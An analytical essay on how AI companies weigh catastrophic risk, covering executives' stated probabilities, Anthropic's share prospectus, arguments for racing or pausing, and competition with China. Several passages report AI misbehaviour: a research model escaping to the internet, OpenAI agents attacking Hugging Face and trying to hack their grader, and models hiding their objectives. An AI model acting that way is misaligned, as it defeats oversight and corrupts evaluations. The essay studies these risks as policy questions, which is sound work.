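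Risk tolerance is harder to infer from behaviour when a decision depends on more than one question. For example, three directors might agree to release a model only if it gives no real help with biological weapons and is well protected against theft.

| | No real help with weapons? | Well protected? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
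| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass and the company releases the model, but if it votes directly on the release, the company does not. An outsider who sees the release may conclude that the directors were willing to take the risk, even though two of the three opposed the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can still be an agent in its own right if it has procedures that keep its judgements consistent. Those judgements may then differ from what most of its members think.

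*Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that the pooled choices of many people can look perfectly rational even when some of those people choose inconsistently. So a company's consistent record of releases doesn't prove that anyone inside it has a consistent view of risk.

It seems reasonable to say that a company has a risk preference if its decisions follow a pattern that would continue under the same people and procedures. A company where one founder makes the final decisions is probably closer to having one than a company where a board, a safety committee and a large investor can each block a release. If the second company does have such a pattern, it needn't match what any one of those three wants.

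### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Ashenfelter's ideal experiment is an outside change that alters the risk and leaves people free to respond. For AI, independent researchers might discover that a safeguard works much less well than a company believed. This would change the estimated danger but not the company's deadlines or rivals. If the company then withdraws a model it had already approved, that is strong evidence against a capability target.

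Comparing how the same company responds to a flaw in only its own models and to one that every developer's models share would help distinguish a risk target from a relative risk rule. Ideally, both responses would come before the press reported the flaws, since embarrassment can also make a company retreat.

A costly stop by the leading developer would be even more informative. The leader could lose a great deal of revenue, and perhaps its lead, whereas a company that is well behind loses little by holding back a model that few customers would have bought. If the leader accepted those losses and gave up the project, we would learn that its estimate of *p* was above B/(B + L), a bound that releases can't provide.

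A short pause says less. Suppose a pause for repairs would lower the chance of catastrophe by *d*, and the delay would cost *c*. The pause is worthwhile if

d × (B + L) > c

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. If those fixes lowered the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point (an invented figure), the pause made sense for a company that thought a catastrophe would be more than 1,000 times as bad as an 11-day delay. That condition is easy to meet when the possible catastrophes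 include human extinction. The pause also doesn't show how much risk would have made OpenAI stop for good, and the company may have wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity as well.

Outsiders also do not know how much danger remained when training restarted. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

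It would also help to know whether a company treats equal risks equally. Suppose two of its models are about equally valuable and equally likely to help someone attack a power grid. If the company delays one for stronger safeguards and releases the other in the week of a rival's launch, it doesn't have a fixed limit and may be following a relative risk rule or no rule.

Even governments are inconsistent in how much they spend to save a life. Ashenfelter cites a survey of safety decisions by American agencies, many of which implied a value per life far above the $1 million to $8 million that researchers usually found. He suggests that environmental groups may have influenced some of the rules, though he calls this controversial. An AI company could be just as inconsistent if its biosecurity team were more persuasive than its cybersecurity team. An outsider could detect this only if somebody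 had measured both risks on the same scale.

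## Probabilities of catastrophe stated by AI company leaders

Applying the test for going ahead, p < B/(B + L), requires an estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe. A few heads of AI companies have publicly given a number, usually in answer to an interviewer, and others have described the danger only in words. The table shows what serving leaders said, which event they or their interviewers meant, and whether they named a date or assumed that laws and company policies would stay as they are.

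| Leader | When | Estimate | Event | Date or policy assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By June 2025 | 10–25% | "p(doom)" | Neither stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Neither stated |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By June 2025 | As high as 20% | AI destroys the world | Neither stated |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | By June 2025 | "Pretty high", no number | "p(doom)" | No date; expects people to act as the danger grows |
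| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction | Neither stated |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2026 | No number | Catastrophe and loss of control | Neither stated |

Amodei had given a range of 10% to 25% by June 2025, when Axios wrote about it, and in September 2025 he said 25%. Journalists don't agree on what the range measures. The June article took it as the chance that AI wipes out the human species, as did *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), but another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, calls it the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Anyone applying the inequality would need to know which is meant, because *L* is far larger if everybody dies. Amodei's September figures, 25% for a very bad outcome and 75% for a very good one, add up to 100%. That leaves no room for a mixed outcome, such as cured cancers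 and mass unemployment, so he was probably giving a rough estimate rather than a calculated one.

According to Axios, Musk said in July 2025, after xAI released its Grok-4 model, that AI would most likely be good. He also said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. If nobody else would build the technology, going ahead at a 20% risk implies judging a catastrophe to be less than four times as bad as success is good. Someone who would find even the bad outcome worth watching has a little less to lose from it, and so would accept a higher risk. It would be unfair to treat Musk's offhand remark as xAI's policy, but it doesn't suggest any level of risk at which he would stop.

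Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he thought humanity becomes more likely to rally and prevent a catastrophe as the risk rises. He was therefore distinguishing the risk if nobody reacts from the risk after people react. To use invented figures, suppose people have a 30% chance of rallying in time when the underlying risk is 10%, and an 80% chance when it is 30%. The final risk is then 7% in the first case and 6% in the second. This is Wilde's thermostat again, applied to the whole of society instead of one driver. It works only if somebody slows down, and each company may expect a rival or the government to do that.

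Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune only that the risk of human extinction was "not zero". She said anything more specific would be a guess, and attributed her caution to being an engineer (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Aircraft engineers do use numerical risk targets, but they have data on how parts fail. "Not zero" could mean one in a billion or nine in ten. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, has said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but this doesn't indicate how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

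### Whether the numbers follow events

If a company bases its decisions on its estimate of the danger, a large change in its behaviour should usually come with a change in the estimate. Amodei's public estimate has hardly changed. Nolan was still quoting 10% to 25% in October 2026, sixteen months after Axios did. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) recounts that in the meantime AI models had hacked companies and broken into government websites during testing.

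Amodei's description of the danger changed much more. In September 2026 he warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from directing swarms of agents able to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and he called for the industry to slow down. Musk's position also changed more than his estimate, which Axios put at up to 20% in June 2025 and about 20% in September 2026. Between those dates, he went from launching Grok-4 in good spirits to agreeing that AI development needs to slow, as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports.

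This is weaker evidence than it seems that the numbers don't drive the decisions. The figure may appear stable only because journalists repeat an old one when nobody has given them a new one. Amodei may also have expected all this. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI had a one in four chance of going very badly presumably expected alarming incidents along the way, and expected events shouldn't change an estimate much. And an executive who agrees that the industry should slow down gives up very little until his own company does it.

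Amodei describes the change as one of emphasis. In 2025 he told Big Technology, in *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. In his January 2026 essay he warned against "doomerism" and called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was caricaturing people more worried than he is to look like the sensible middle. Either way, a leader who thinks pessimism makes disaster more likely has a motive to keep his stated probability down, whatever he believes the probability to be.

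Altman's emphasis also varies. He told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In a Politico interview published on 4 October 2026, he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He was arguing against letting one laboratory control the technology and hand out its benefits. Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* reports that he would reject such control even if it prevented every major hack and scam, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI.

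These remarks are consistent, because Altman weighs ordinary harms against benefits but refuses catastrophic ones outright. *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) notes that he rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control in the same interview. But refusing a danger outright makes sense only if a company can eliminate it. If the company can only reduce the danger, someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

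### Refusing to name an acceptable level

The day after Politico published the interview, Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe AI could cause. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%. KSAT quotes her as saying, "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She added that "we" should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control.

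Menin called this "flippant at best". She concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, according to the news site Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026). However, Anthropic's chief executive had given a figure on stage in Washington a year earlier.

Taken literally, Dwyer's answer commits OpenAI to a limit below 1%. That limit would be demanding, because a company that doesn't know whether the chance is 1% or 20% cannot show that it is under 1%, and so should not train the model. Yet OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models four days before the hearing. It may have believed that it had a strong enough case for those models. Menin had asked about AI in general, while Dwyer's condition for training concerned particular models. The combined risk can exceed 1% even if each model's risk is below 1%. For example,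 ten models that each carried an independent 0.5% risk would together carry a risk of about 5%.

But Dwyer then said that what mattered was OpenAI's commitment to safety, not the percentage. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, also emphasized effort, telling the council that "we have to work relentlessly" on the science of reducing the risks, according to The Indian Express. A surgeon can be completely committed to a patient's safety during an operation that kills one patient in five. A company with a risk target has to care about the percentage, because it is trying to hold that percentage steady. An "extremely strong case" could replace a number if OpenAI said who judges it and what evidence would defeat it.

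Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when the council raised Altman's remark about bad things, Dwyer replied that "clearly some risks are unacceptable" but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Most people would agree with both statements, whether they would stop at a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe or continue at one in three, so the reply does not show what level of risk Dwyer considers unacceptable.

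A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to the way people used to imagine building AI, as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what people do. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Nobody can reduce the risk to zero, he wrote, but the right choices can make it "very small".

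On this view, his 25% is partly a forecast of how people, including his own staff, will behave. Suppose the risk is 1% if developers and governments choose well and 50% if they choose badly (these figures are again invented). An overall estimate of 25% then means he thinks bad choices are about as likely as good ones. He can believe this and also believe that AI could be very safe.

Amodei's argument makes the idea of a risk target more relevant. A developer facing fixed odds could only choose whether to build, but one that can raise and lower the risk can also hold it at a chosen level. It is fair to ask what that level is, and "very small" is too vague an answer. Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million, while someone used to thinking about a 25% risk might reasonably call 1% very small.

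Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and he writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is a weak condition for stopping, because something can be possible without being likely. Anthropic could put the chance of disaster at 50% and continue without breaking Amodei's word, as long as it still believed it was possible to build AI safely. He justifies building AI at all by arguing that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

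### The share prospectus

In the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors of concerns that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share them. It said that it tries to reduce such risks but that there can be "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the public can face lawsuits if they conceal a danger from investors, so one would expect them to choose their words more carefully in a prospectus than on a podcast, where a vague answer about extinction carries no penalty.

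A company can hold its risk steady only if it can measure that risk, so some of the less dramatic admissions matter more here. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The models also write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to catch it. Anthropic also warns that progress might run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which means its measurements may get worse as the danger grows.

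None of the warnings that Nolan, Boston 25 News and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quote gives a probability, or a level of risk at which Anthropic would stop. This is weak evidence about whether the company has such a level, because lawyers write this part of a prospectus largely for protection. The Columbia law professor John Coffee explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once the regulator has signed off on the disclosures, they limit a company's liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. The company therefore has a reason to list every harm it can think of, likely or not. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business.

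Anthropic also wants people to buy its shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misaligned models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. A precise probability would frighten buyers and give a court something definite to compare with the company's conduct.

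Outsiders also cannot infer the risk from what insurers or investors charge for it. An insurance premium would provide a financially backed outside estimate, but Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors have no reason to price in extinction, although Brad Gerstner, whose firm co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, posted that "the market knows how to price risk". As thezvi points out, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 20% chance could sensibly pay almost the same for a share, because neither would be alive to bear the loss.

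OpenAI has no public counterpart to this. It filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, but on 12 September Altman said it no longer planned to list that year. He told Fortune that listing then would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety".

### Whether a guess is worth anything

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. He has also told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees that any figure is a wild guess but says an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a figure of 99.99%. These specialists know the same facts, so their large differences probably come mostly from temperament and assumptions.

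The case against such numbers is that neither data nor feedback constrains them. Insurers can count past fires, and weather forecasters can improve their methods when their forecasts are wrong. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and no one would survive to correct an underestimate. The numbers may also mislead people, because 25% from a chief executive sounds like something his company has measured.

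The reply is that a company has to decide whether to build the system even if it refuses to estimate the risk, and that decision makes sense only given some view of the odds. A rough estimate may be enough. A company that accepts at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe should stop whether the risk is 1% or 50%. The uncertainty matters only when the company's limit falls within the range of estimates.

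This seems right for a single decision about whether to build, but it doesn't help a company with a risk target, which has to notice when its risk has changed. Suppose a new safeguard reduces the danger by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Both figures lie well inside Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, so Anthropic couldn't use the range to tell that it now has room for a more capable model.

A survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland gives a better-defined estimate for comparison. The researchers estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to Axios, they put it at 12% for harm from AI's dangerous capabilities and 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. These categories probably overlap, so the figures can't simply be added. Both figures assume efforts to reduce the danger, and without those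 efforts the estimates rise above 20%. Like Amodei, the researchers think the risk depends on what people do, but they expect much of it to remain despite those efforts. Averaging their estimates evens out individual quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

The 12% is close to the leaders' numbers but refers to a far milder event, since a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. If Amodei's 25% refers to extinction, he is much more worried than these researchers, although he set no deadline. He may be no more worried than they are if it refers to a catastrophe of the size they had in mind. The definition also matters for Altman's distinction between bad things and catastrophes. He counts a major hack among the bad things he would not give up open access to prevent, but a large enough hack would be a catastrophe under the survey's definition.

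## The argument that someone else would build it

The reasoning behind Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk by existing predates both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". They co-founded OpenAI that December. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

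In the email, Altman compared two possible builders of AI and preferred one, without saying how dangerous he thought AI was. OpenAI's founders later made the same comparison among themselves. In September 2017, two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too. Musk later left and founded xAI, and Amodei left to found Anthropic. Altman and Musk had started OpenAI because others would build AI anyway, and for the founders of xAI and Anthropic, those others included OpenAI.

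A founder who worries only about careless rivals should welcome a careful one taking the lead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and the charter sets no level of danger at which OpenAI would refuse to help.

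Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the promise out of a new list of commitments. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to need, at times, to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, since the charter was still on its website in June. But Anthropic describes itself in much the same terms as the charter uses for the kind of rival OpenAI promised to step aside for, and OpenAI has kept competing with it.

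Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident it would go well. Those views alone would justify caution rather than building AI. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic says it is making a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it believes it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the position to others.

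Amodei also argues that one careful company can make the others safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for the same recruits. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

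### The arithmetic

Suppose that if one company stays out of AI development, the other developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company is more careful, so the chance is 12% if it builds the first truly powerful system, and it has a one in four chance of being first. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%, which is a quarter of 12% plus three quarters of 20%.

But one more strong competitor makes everybody hurry. If the hurry adds one percentage point to the danger whoever wins, the total is 19%, and the company still does some good by joining. If it adds four points, the total is 22%, and the company should stay out. The break-even point is two. (All these figures are invented.)

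The argument depends only on how much a company changes the risk by joining, so a company that lowers it from 90% to 89% has the same case for joining as one that lowers it from 20% to 19%. Because the argument sets no upper limit on acceptable risk, someone who accepts it could sincerely go on building while thinking disaster almost certain. The argument is a public-spirited version of the relative risk rule. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model join a race they dislike because they might win the prize, whereas these founders say they join to protect everyone.

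The comparison also assumes that the other developers would act the same way whether or not the company stayed. Each of five companies could truthfully say that the world would be a little more dangerous if it alone dropped out, but that wouldn't show that the world is safer with all five than with none.

Nobody can measure the two effects, because that would require knowing how the last ten years would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic. Founders presumably tend to overrate their own carefulness, which makes the first effect look bigger than it is. They are also badly placed to notice how much they frighten their competitors.

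If someone else would build AI anyway, someone else would also deliver most of the cures and economic growth, so these benefits do little to support the argument. A company that uses the argument to excuse its share of the danger can take credit only for benefits that it delivers sooner, or distributes better, than its rivals would have.

### Whether its holders act on it

If a company builds AI only because worse companies otherwise would, it should slow down when it is ahead, since nobody careless is about to overtake it. It should also want binding rules, including for itself, and try not to make its rivals hurry.

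Frontier AI leaders have a poor record of slowing down when they are ahead. In *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that, the critic says, Anthropic itself described as advancing the frontier. The releases are public, but the claim about early impressions rests on what people remember being told.

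In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the frontier would stop advancing if the company with the top-ranked model refused to use it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. Howard said Anthropic, which he considered the top laboratory, had chosen the opposite policy despite saying it wanted a slowdown. He doesn't want a slowdown himself. His proposal would work only if each new leader accepted the same restriction, since a rival with access to the best model might soon build a better one.

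Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better from the front, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the company's 2023 statement, wrote that the end result looked like an accelerated race, and that even a one in three chance of a really pessimistic scenario was a lot to be accelerating towards.

Altman's record on regulation is mixed. In his first email to Musk he wrote that the new laboratory would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, according to The Decoder. In 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever called for an international body that could inspect AI systems and restrict their use. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare pentru a preveni distrugerea*,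 they also wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They were using the claim from 2015, that the technology is hard to stop, as a reason to regulate it rather than to get to it before Google.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found this hard to take seriously from a company that would keep earning billions in revenue during a pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that the laboratories had no way to confirm that rivals had stopped. In July Amodei, his co-founders and senior staff signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company backed the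 letter's call for a deliberate pace, according to *Anthropic Backs AI Safety Petition Citing Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei thought every developer should act as if this had happened to them.

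In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Both reasons concern a danger that all the leading companies share. A company that only compared itself with its rivals would have no reason to slow down if everyone's models became more dangerous together, so the essay is some evidence that Amodei cares about the absolute risk.

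Amodei's plan for dealing with this depended heavily on others. Anthropic took only one of its three steps alone, which was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Another step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some forms of this were legally difficult and would need government support. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

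So Anthropic committed immediately to being monitored, but made slowing down conditional on others. That order makes sense because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a joint stop is much easier when each firm would quickly notice that the other had stopped, and evaluators inside every company could provide that information. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company would lose by slowing down alone.

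Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Two days later he went further on one point than Amodei, who had said that companies could not coordinate without an antitrust exemption. Altman answered that they could start without waiting for one, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, this rules out the relative risk rule, because a rival's conduct could never excuse a company's own. But Altman didn't say how much risk counts as reckless.

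Musk answered, "Dario is right". He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei had described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a public product. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

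### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei asked for a law and announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without one. The table lists his demands from both essays alongside these steps. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes most of the steps.

| What Amodei wants from every frontier developer | What Anthropic has done alone |
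|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Committed to this in September and has begun working with them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor | Is trying out a wait of 14 days |
| No training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities, with authorities able to block it | Has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment |
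| Agreed limits on the pace of development | Nothing binding, because this needs rivals and governments |

Unlike the evaluators, the training delay slows Anthropic down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Under a relative risk rule, a rival's progress should make a company less careful, but Anthropic became more careful. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, so embarrassment is a less likely explanation than it would be for a pause during a scandal.

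The sacrifice is still limited. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company with a lead of a few months could also lose six weeks and still be ahead. The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. All this would fit a company that slows down only as far as its competitors allow. Extending the delay while a rival was pulling ahead would be much harder to explain that way. Amodei says the delay will be longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

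OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published a few hours later, also repeatedly discusses what rivals are doing. They complain that they make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and they want shared standards so that the more careful companies don't fall behind. They also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it.

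That is an absolute limit, at least on paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2015 email. If AI is coming whatever OpenAI does, OpenAI's refusal would only leave someone else to surrender control. The refusal makes sense if Altman no longer believes this, or if he expects his rivals to refuse too. He and Brockman also say that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

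Amodei wants legislators to answer those questions, and critics suspect his motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said of the November proposals that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let incumbents keep others out. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public sight, whereas the argument over AI rules is public.

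A company might lobby for a law to restrain careless rivals or to shut out new ones, so the lobbying alone is weak evidence of either motive. The details fit the first motive better. The waiting period would fall mainly on whichever company had just made a big advance and would hardly affect a start-up with a weaker model. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed the rules, and an incumbent seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for that.

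### Critics and the reply

thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race "to the top" on safety, and that this pushes its rivals into both races. This might be worthwhile if the safety standard at the top were high enough, but he thinks it is still woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. By the arithmetic above, a company content with second place would lose some of its good influence but would also speed up development less. Amodei says Anthropic's track record supports its strategy, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He doesn't explain why the extra influence that comes with first place outweighs the extra speed.

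In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed the premise that nobody can stop AI. She pointed out that people have slowed or abandoned many valuable technologies, such as human cloning, because they seemed dangerous or wrong. She also questioned whether AI is an ordinary arms race. If winning is likely to kill the winner too, a country or company may do better not to race, even when others do.

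The precedents don't all support her. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of safety. The rivals there were scientists, though, and the article says commercial rivals rarely hold back. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

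The reply to both critics is that a company which stops alone leaves the least careful developers in front. Its researchers would probably take jobs with its rivals, which could also rent the computers it no longer needed. It would have less money for safety work, and politicians would have less reason to listen to it. If the company really had been lowering the total risk from 20% to 19%, stopping would raise the risk again, with no benefit beyond clearing the company's conscience.

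This seems a strong argument against closing down, but it is a much weaker one against going slower. A company with a three-month lead can delay for part of that time and remain ahead, and Anthropic has just shown that a developer can postpone a major training run and stay in business. The argument also doesn't justify trying to lead in the first place.

Companies also think stopping is undesirable for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said in 2023 that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Amodei now calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. Only the first would no longer apply if everyone stopped together.

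thezvi therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. In January Amodei had said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined. If he still would, then his rivals really are what keeps Anthropic building. If he wouldn't, as thezvi suspects, Anthropic would go on building even in a world where nobody else was going to.

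## The argument from competition with China

When Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he mainly means China. People who argue this way often merge two claims. One is that Chinese developers would build dangerous AI anyway, so American restraint wouldn't prevent an accident. This is the argument that another company would build it, applied to a country. The other claim is that a Chinese lead in AI would be a disaster even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

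Someone who believes the second claim can rationally accept a higher risk of an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI accident would do the world 100 units of harm, whoever caused it, and that if the US slows down, China takes the lead and runs a 10% risk of an accident. Someone who thinks a safe Chinese lead is no worse than a safe American one expects 10 units of harm if the US slows down, so they should want the US to race only if racing carries a risk below 10%. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would do 20 units of harm even without an accident expects 28 units, 10 from the possible accident and 18 from the 90% chance that China leads safely. This person should accept an American accident risk of up to 28%.

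In general, the limit is

q + (1 − q) × D/L

where *q* is the accident risk under a Chinese lead, *D* is the harm of a Chinese lead without an accident, and *L* is the harm of an accident. If human extinction is a thousand times as bad as Chinese dominance, the second claim raises the limit only from 10% to about 10.1%. If a permanent dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, the limit is 55%.

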